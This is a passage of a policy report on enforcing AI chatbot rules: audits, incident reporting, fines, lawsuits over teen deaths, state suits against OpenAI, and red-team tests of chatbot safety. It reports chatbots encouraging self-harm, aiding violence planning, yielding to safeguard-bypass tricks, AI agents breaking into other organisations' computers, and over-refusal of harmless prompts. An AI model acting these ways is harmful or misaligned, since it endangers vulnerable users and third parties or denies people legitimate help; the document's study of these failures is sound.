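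Partial labelling can also mislead people about unlabelled content. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers became more likely to believe false headlines that did not. The same may well happen with synthetic media. If honest companies label their pictures and fraudsters don't, viewers who have learned to look for the label will have more reason to trust the fraudsters' pictures.

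## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

A generative AI product can comply with the rules at launch and break them a month later, because its provider can change the model, the filters or the age check at any time. Regulators therefore have to keep checking products after release. They rely mostly on what companies report, but also use complaints, audits and occasional tests of their own.

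### Reports, complaints and tests

Under Australia's codes and standards, the provider of a standalone chatbot reports on its compliance only when eSafety asks. The provider then has two months to submit a report on the most recent calendar year. The report must explain what the provider did to comply and why those steps were appropriate, and state how many complaints it received about breaches. Some services must also report their average number of monthly users and the amount of child sexual exploitation material they found. Providers must keep records of their safety measures for two years so that eSafety can check the reports against them.

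The eSafety Commissioner does not intend to publish these reports, so the public may learn less from the binding codes than it did from the transparency notices sent to four companion apps, which concerned unenforceable expectations.

When providers have to tell eSafety about a risky change, it wants notice in advance, or within two weeks afterwards at the latest. Providers that must refer unresolved complaints to eSafety have to send the details themselves, not just give the user a link to its complaint form.

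Regulators can also test products themselves. An official can easily find a missing age check by opening an account, but it is much harder to discover that a chatbot encourages self-harm only after five hours of conversation. In the UK, Ofcom can appoint an outside expert to examine a provider's systems at the provider's expense.

### Audits and data for researchers

From January 2027, the EU's Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to pay for an independent audit of ChatGPT at least once a year. The auditor will give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", OpenAI will have a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

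An auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result, and the same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row, but the company still chooses its auditor. The auditor also has to judge whether safeguards are reasonable and effective without an official pass mark for chatbots, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same evidence.

The Act also gives outside researchers two ways to get data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

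Public data will be of limited use for studying chatbots because their conversations are private. Vetted access could reveal much more. For example, a researcher might ask OpenAI how often its self-harm classifier raises a flag and what ChatGPT does next, without reading anyone's messages. Companies may resist such requests. In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier.

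### Incident reports

California and New York require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

These laws concern catastrophes, not everyday harm to users. SB 53 requires developers to report, for example, injuries caused by a model that escapes their control. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a teenager died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, the developer would not normally have to report the death under SB 53, even if the chatbot had encouraged it.

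The EU's rules for the most capable models come closer to covering such a case. They define a death, or serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, as a serious incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers 10 days to make a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. However, these duties fall on the model's developer, which may know little about what happened in another company's companion app.

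US rules for medical devices offer a model for reporting everyday harm. Manufacturers must report a death within 30 days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to it. A similar rule for chatbots would give regulators a record of possible cases without requiring anyone to prove the cause first. Providers often won't know that a user has died, so the rule would work mainly when a family or the police told them. That would still be better than learning of deaths from lawsuits, which only some families bring.

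### How eSafety enforces a code

eSafety usually starts with the mildest step that seems likely to work, and it concentrates on systemic failures rather than single incidents. Suppose Juno, the invented companion app with 6,000 users under 18, still only asks users to type in their age.

1. **Informal request.** eSafety learns of the problem, perhaps from a complaint, and asks the company to fix it.
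2. **Investigation.** If the company does nothing, eSafety can demand documents and question people. Anyone who refuses without a valid reason can face criminal or civil penalties. It is up to the company to show that it has complied with the code.
3. **Direction to comply.** If eSafety decides that Juno has broken the code, it can order the company to comply. It can also issue a formal warning or accept an undertaking, which is a promise that a court can enforce.
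4. **Court.** If the company disobeys the direction, eSafety can ask a court for a financial penalty or an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

eSafety can issue directions to comply only for codes, so it could skip step 3 if Juno broke the industry standard on unlawful material. In extreme cases, it can ask the Federal Court to order a provider to stop offering its service in Australia. It can do this only if the provider has broken the relevant rules at least twice in 12 months and the service poses a significant safety risk to the community.

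This gradual approach often makes sense, because a company that makes an honest mistake may fix it within days. However, a company seems able to ignore a code until eSafety issues a direction, then obey and avoid any court penalty for the earlier period. It can also ask a tribunal to review the direction, which may cause further delay.

### Maximum penalties

An Australian court can fine a corporation up to A$49.5 million for each breach, at the December 2025 rate, whatever its revenue. British and EU maximums depend at least partly on revenue. The table compares the maximums for a very large company and a small one.

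| Law | Maximum penalty | Company with £10 billion in revenue | Company with £2 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's codes and standards | A$49.5 million per breach | A$49.5 million | A$49.5 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | £1 billion | £18 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | £600 million | £120,000 |
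| EU data protection law (GDPR), serious breaches | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | £400 million | €20 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (for small companies, whichever is lower) | £700 million | £140,000 |

For the large company, Australia's maximum for one breach is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, although a court can punish several breaches. For the small company, the Australian and British maximums are far more than it could pay. Actual fines are usually much lower than the maximums because authorities and courts must consider whether a penalty is proportionate.

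In the US, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets an injured user sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This right could help users if the state's lawyers are busy with larger cases.

### Orders to change, delete or block

An order to change a product can protect users more than a fine, because a rich company may treat a fine as a business expense. Regulators can sometimes stop a practice without a final ruling. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

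Some authorities can also make a company delete what it built with data it should not have used. In 2022 the FTC secured an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy data that the Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13, along with any models or algorithms they had built with it. The FTC had earlier ordered the photo app Everalbum to destroy models that used its customers' biometric information. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites both orders as precedents for chatbot companies.

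Deleting a model also removes whatever it learned from the data, but this is a drastic remedy for a large chatbot because the data may be a tiny part of the training material and retraining could be very expensive.

Blocking is the usual last resort against a company that won't cooperate. British courts can order internet providers to block a service and payment companies to stop dealing with it. Italy has effectively kept the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek out of its market since 2025 because the company failed to engage with EU data protection law.

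### Italy's fines against ChatGPT and Replika

Italy's Garante issued its emergency order against ChatGPT ten days after a data breach on 20 March 2023, but did not begin formal proceedings until January 2024. It fined OpenAI €15 million that November.

The fine was based largely on the same complaints as the 2023 order, which concerned the legal basis for training, what OpenAI told people and the lack of age checks. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to it. Besides the fine, it ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

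On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. But in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its base in the EU. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

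The Garante had argued that the breaches it punished were complete by February 2024, and that it had sent Ireland the files on those that were continuing. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead authority if the first has not made a final decision.

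The one-stop shop ensures that 27 authorities can't give a company conflicting orders. But under the ruling, a company can change its regulator halfway through a case by setting up an office in another country. The ruling also leaves the main legal questions open. PPC Land cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The Garante said in March that it would need to see the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal. The full reasons became available on 28 May.

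By March 2026, three years after ChatGPT's launch, no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The EU's only fine for that period had failed on a point of procedure. The emergency order had worked within weeks because OpenAI was willing to change its product to restore its service.

The Garante took similar action against the companion chatbot Replika, suspending it in February 2023 over risks to children and fining its developer, Luka, €5 million more than two years later. Besides the lack of age checks, it found that Luka had no legal basis for processing users' data, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante also ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR, according to EDPB's *AI*, and opened a separate investigation into how Luka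 trained its model. Luka's appeal was already pending when the Garante announced the fine in May 2025, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025). The Rome ruling would help Luka only if the company had also acquired a base in another EU country before the Garante made its decision.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The FTC's completed cases on generative AI have mostly concerned false claims and misuse by customers, not emotional harm. Examples include the action against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer" and one against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use the tool to flood websites with fake reviews, and in December 2024 it finalised an order barring Rytr from offering a review-writing service.

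A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A reasonable argument for this decision is that a tool that can write fake reviews can also help real customers write honest ones. But the reversal shows that a company's federal duties can change when the government changes, even if the law stays the same.

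The FTC's power to fine companies is also limited. It generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act, but it can seek one if a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule, such as the rule on children's privacy. WW International paid $1.5 million under that rule.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Private lawsuits have done more than government cases to establish whether chatbot companies owe their users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure them. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 over her son's death. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

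The May 2025 ruling that let the product liability claims proceed also allowed negligence claims. The judge accepted that a company might owe users a duty of care if it releases a product that creates a foreseeable risk to them. She declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Character.AI settled that case and several others in early 2026, and the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. The ruling shows that such a claim can get past a company's first objections, but no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

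Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can relieve others of liability even if they were careless. Courts make exceptions, for example when someone had a special responsibility for the person who died.

The family of Adam Raine, the California teenager after whom Adam's Law is named, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but ChatGPT kept talking to him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used the product.

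If the family's figure is right, it is strong evidence that OpenAI could have recognised the danger, which bears on whether it took reasonable care, but much weaker evidence that a better response would have saved him. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals does not excuse the product if other replies in the same conversations encouraged him. A jury would have to consider the whole record, including what else was happening in his life.

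Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California's courts by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Families suing over a death still have to prove that the product contributed to it.

### State lawsuits

State attorneys general can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by suing under consumer protection law. If a company told parents that its chatbot was safe when it was not, a state can challenge the claim without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

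In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state's Attorney General sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The complaint alleges that the company reused users' data to adjust its model and concealed facts about its collection of children's data. It also alleges that the company violated the state's privacy law, including by failing to obtain parental consent. Mondaq reports that Kentucky wants money and changes to the company's practices.

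Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company under their consumer protection laws. The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests the product. They are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

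OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune points out that all the states' allegations may predate that version. If so, a court could still punish past conduct, but the states would need current evidence to justify new safeguards. Some may come from Common Sense Media, a watchdog group that found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

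California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers, not harm to people who use ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The eight states' complaints cover both the break-ins and harm to users. Their courts will have to separate the two, because evidence about a rogue agent does little to show whether ChatGPT gives teenagers good advice.

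These cases against OpenAI are all at an early stage. The states have some reason for optimism, because Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. That settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. But it binds only Meta, so its competitors can keep the same features until someone sues them or legislators act.

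### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's lawsuit and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, before those investigations led to a general settlement. Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

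The states were worried about both the data and the product. Character.AI held private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The company's limits on minors' use were largely voluntary, so a new owner might reverse them. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set.

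The leading bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up the day before Character.AI named it in court documents. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million for the platform and its models. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. Character.AI announced on 2 December that the new owner would not receive the accounts of under-18 users or the associated data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Both sales needed approval from the court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

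Leaving out the minors' accounts improves on the original plan, and the states' objections probably helped bring about the change. But the company relied for years on the ages users typed in, so the new owner may still receive chats from children who claimed to be adults. The sale also includes the AI models, which, as Jones points out, may retain traces of minors' chats.

Bankruptcy also weakens the threat of a fine. US law generally lets a state continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company, but the state has to claim any money it wins alongside the company's other creditors. In a liquidation, fines usually rank behind ordinary debts. Kentucky's decision to sue the founders personally may therefore be important.

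### Small and foreign providers

Many smaller providers are much harder for regulators to reach than Character.AI, which had lawyers, assets and an American court overseeing it. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Fines of this size might deter a small company that wants to do business in the UK, but they would do little to deter one that expects never to pay.

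Some foreign companies openly refuse to pay fines. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. Although 4chan is not a generative AI product, a companion app company with no staff or assets in the UK could make the same argument.

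A government can avoid this problem by suing in the provider's home country, as British Columbia did when it took OpenAI to court in California. Such a case is expensive, and the government may have to rely on foreign law instead of its own safety rules. Suing abroad is therefore realistic against a company as large as OpenAI, but not against hundreds of small companion apps. For those apps, as for nudification tools, regulators will probably achieve more by putting pressure on app stores, payment companies and search engines.

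## Whether the rules change products and reduce harm

Three questions need separate evidence: whether companies comply, whether their products behave differently, and whether fewer people come to harm. For example, a state could require chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Every provider could comply and the chatbots could reliably show the number, yet no more people might call than before.

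### What would count as an answer

Compliance is the easiest to study because researchers can check a sample of products for the required feature before and after a rule applies. The 2025 survey of how 50 image generators marked their output provides a baseline for the EU's labelling duty, and researchers now need to repeat it.

Researchers can test whether a product's behavior changes by sending it the same messages before and after a rule takes effect. They should also send the messages to a similar product that the rule doesn't cover, because chatbots often change for other reasons.

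Harm is much harder to measure. A provider could give a safeguard to some users at random and follow what happens to them, as in the trials of single safeguards. To study a whole law, researchers can compare states that adopt similar laws at different times, such as New York in November 2025 and Washington in January 2027. If self-harm fell in New York but not in Washington between those dates, the law might be the reason.

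Suicides are too rare to be a good measure of whether one state's law reduces harm. Suppose a state has 100 teenage suicides a year and its law prevents five. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about ten (the square root of 100), so the effect would be undetectable. Hospital visits for self-harm are far more common and would make a better measure.

Death statistics can show the effect of a product rule after enough years. In 1998 the UK limited how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one packet. Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that there had been about 765 fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales over the following 11 years. They could make this estimate because death certificates record the drug. A similar estimate for AI companion laws would be harder because death certificates don't record whether the person had been talking to a chatbot,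 and New York's law, the first in force, is only 13 months old.

### The same test, run twice

Most of the recent evidence is about how products behave, and it comes from researchers who pose as teenagers or people in distress. The most informative tests use the same prompts before and after a known change.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and an AI playing a teenager. Clinicians wrote the 106 starting situations, and another AI judged the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the conversations with and without a hidden instruction to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, which also included the user's age.

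The second test concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts on the same kinds of accounts, some before the launch and some after. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives the institute's detailed figures.

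The third comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which in 2025 gave the same 120 prompts to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5. Kaun (2026) presented the results for the Center.

| What the testers counted | First run | Second run | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria that 18 chatbots failed | 43.3% | 24.9% | Instruction about a teenage user |
| Failures on emotional dependence | 54% | 15% | Instruction about a teenage user |
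| Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% | Instruction about a teenage user |
| ChatGPT replies naming a hotline, where reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted | 33% | 23% | Launch of teen mode |
| ChatGPT replies referring the teenager to a health professional | 68% | 58% | Launch of teen mode |
| Harmful ChatGPT replies on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs | 43% | 53% | GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o |

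The first comparison is the cleanest because the researchers changed only the instruction. It supports laws that require providers to identify which users are minors and treat them differently. An instruction can apparently stop a chatbot from acting like a best friend, but it doesn't help the chatbot detect hints. In conversations where self-harm came up, the rate of failure to respond properly also stayed close to 75%.

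The results for ChatGPT's teen mode are mixed. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, but it named hotlines less often. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) adds that the chatbot's answers in a crisis had become shorter and generally better in substance. However, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering a parental alert.

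*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes these findings, saying much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. OpenAI's larger-scale data also show that it displayed hotlines to under-18s more often during the period. That doesn't refute the test, because displays could rise if more teenagers were in distress or if OpenAI recognised more users as teenagers. To challenge the hotline findings, OpenAI would need to publish the share of cases warranting a hotline in which one appeared.

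The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, 63 harmful replies against 52, may be noise. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

The Center's other figures are also weak evidence of a trend. In its first test, in August 2025, it posed as 13-year-olds and rated more than half of the replies to 1,200 prompts as dangerous, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, although Kaun's slides give 43%. In November 2026 it reported 41%, rising to 82% with simple tricks for getting around safeguards (Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026)). These figures show that dangerous replies remain easy to get, but not whether ChatGPT has become safer, because the share of harmful replies depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose.

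### What happens after "no thanks"

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested the kind of crisis referral that California requires of companion chatbots. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots that each opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The chatbots gave a referral to outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they gave it in the first reply.

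The scripted user then refused the help up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals, and in OpenAI's two pairs persistence fell by about half. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

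A chatbot that drops the subject after one "no thanks" would seem to satisfy a duty to refer. More persistence isn't necessarily better, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but, after the subject changed, rarely asked whether the user was safe, while the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked why the person didn't want it, although addressing people's reasons increased the use of crisis services in the Koko trial.

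A company and a campaigner could honestly cite very different results on referrals, because tests differ in what they cover and count. Nepal and colleagues found referrals in every conversation, but their user stated suicidal thoughts outright, and they counted any suggestion to contact another person. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a hotline in only 23% of replies, but it counted hotlines separately and also covered conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders.

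### Violence, and the harms that get less attention

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN also tested whether chatbots would help plan violence. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that they ran 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and analysed 720 responses. The testers posed as 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association.

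Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. That is fair, since 720 responses is about 72 per chatbot, which is too few to rank the chatbots in the middle but enough to distinguish Claude from Meta AI.

Follow-up studies have tended to find much more improvement on suicide and self-harm than on other topics. Companies seem to have worked hardest on the failures that led to lawsuits and headlines. Schoene and Canca of Northeastern University had earlier found a lack of safeguards on suicide and self-harm. When they tested again, most models withstood repeated attempts to get around the safeguards on those two topics but failed on others, such as eating disorders and drug use, according to Northeastern Global News. A November 2025 Common Sense Media report, quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*,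 found that chatbots often replied appropriately to clear prompts in brief exchanges but did dramatically worse in long conversations.

### Where users go

The best evidence of users evading a restriction on a chatbot comes from Italy in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there after the Garante's order. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass blocks rose significantly. But these were adults who wanted ChatGPT for work, and a 14-year-old who wants a romantic chatbot may be more or less determined to get around a restriction.

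The best measurements of the effects of age checks come from pornography sites, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied US states that required such checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, though in most of these states it complied by blocking all users. Searches for a big site that ignored the laws rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 24%. In the UK, Ofcom reported that daily use of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 people before age checks became compulsory in July 2025 to more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Neither source separates children from adults, many of whom don't want to show identification to a pornography site.

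If companion apps follow the same pattern, strict rules will move some users from apps with weak safeguards to apps with none. Users can avoid the rules more completely by running a model on a home computer. The Internet Watch Foundation found in 2023 that offenders were already making abuse images this way. Most of the rules did not exist yet, so the finding shows that this is possible but not that regulation drove anyone to do it.

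### Withdrawals, refusals and costs

Some providers leave a market or remove a feature instead of adding safeguards. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Character.AI removed its chat for under-18s. Losing a companion chatbot can hurt its users. In February 2023, the month the Garante acted against Replika, the app's maker removed erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues later found more negative emotion and talk of mental health problems in users' Reddit posts after the change. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, but a regulator that orders a sudden change to such an app should expect some distress.

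A cautious chatbot may also refuse harmless questions. Röttger and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and GPT-4 about 6%. In a larger test the next year, Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. These models are several generations old, and neither test measured the effect of a law. The results still support testing for needless refusals as well as harmful answers, as China does. Nepal and colleagues also cite an argument that safety training makes chatbots less clinically helpful by inserting crisis resources where they don't belong.

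The cost to small companies is hard to measure. The GDPR, which has applied to apps of every size since 2018, offers an indirect comparison. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store left after it took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps presumably had little value. Chatbot rules might burden small firms less, since many of the heaviest duties depend on a service's size or risk, but age checks and regular testing cost a company with seven employees far more per user than OpenAI.

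### Why a rule rarely gets clear credit

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's family sued the company. At the time, California's companion chatbot bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature. The lawsuit, the press coverage and the coming law could each explain the change, and all three probably contributed. Companies often act before a rule takes effect, so a study that compares the month before that date with the month after may find no difference even when the rule worked.

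Published explanations don't settle what caused a product to change. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which catalogues companies' responses to AI incidents, includes OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks. The entry's source is an article about a Center for Countering Digital Hate study, but that article attributed the change to broader criticism of how ChatGPT treats people in distress. The possible causes also influence one another. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Center says its research is helping the state's case. If ChatGPT improves next year, the Center's research, the lawsuit and Oregon's new chatbot law will all be plausible causes.

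A new model can affect a product's safety more than anything else, including regulation. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as that they should join extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. All three companies sell in much the same markets under much the same laws, so the laws can't explain the difference.

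Product changes made in only one country are better evidence that its rules caused them. Character.AI and Chai made changes specifically for Australians around the time the new codes took effect. Australian regulation is the obvious explanation, since a lawsuit in Florida would not explain why the changes were specific to Australians. The companies' own records, some of which the FTC has demanded, would be even better evidence.

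### The case against the rules, and the reply

*Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), from the American free-market think tank AEI, argues that Australia acted on anecdotes and a few highly publicised cases. Its best example is an education minister who said at the launch of an official review of bullying that chatbots were telling children to kill themselves, although the review did not mention chatbots.

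A sceptic can also cite evidence that the rules are ineffective. The best-known duty is referral to a crisis line, which every chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' test already provided, including general-purpose models tested outside any app. Newer versions gave up sooner, while the law was in force. Most of the leading nudification sites stayed online when the EU's ban began, and the pornography data suggest that many users will move to services that ignore the rules. On this view, regulation burdens companies that were already trying to prevent harm without reaching those that weren't.

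Part of this argument is right. In October 2025, AEI correctly noted that little was known about Australian children's use of chatbots, though eSafety's survey has since filled much of that gap. A duty that stops at the first referral probably does add little for the leading models.

The reply is that companies left to themselves produce very uneven products. eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a prompt, so a duty to do so would have required a change to those products. Claude's results on violence show that a chatbot can refuse to help a supposed 13-year-old plan an attack, yet Meta, which has plenty of engineers, released one that helped almost every time. A minimum standard is meant for cases like these, where a safeguard is feasible but some companies don't adopt it.

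A rule can protect the people who don't evade it, so evasion is a weaker objection than it looks. The fall in British VPN use after August 2025 also suggests that some of the initial rush to VPNs was temporary. An age check may stop a child who stumbles on an explicit companion app, even if it never stops one who sets out to find it. Regulators could measure how many children are in each group by asking the same children about the same apps before and after a check is introduced.
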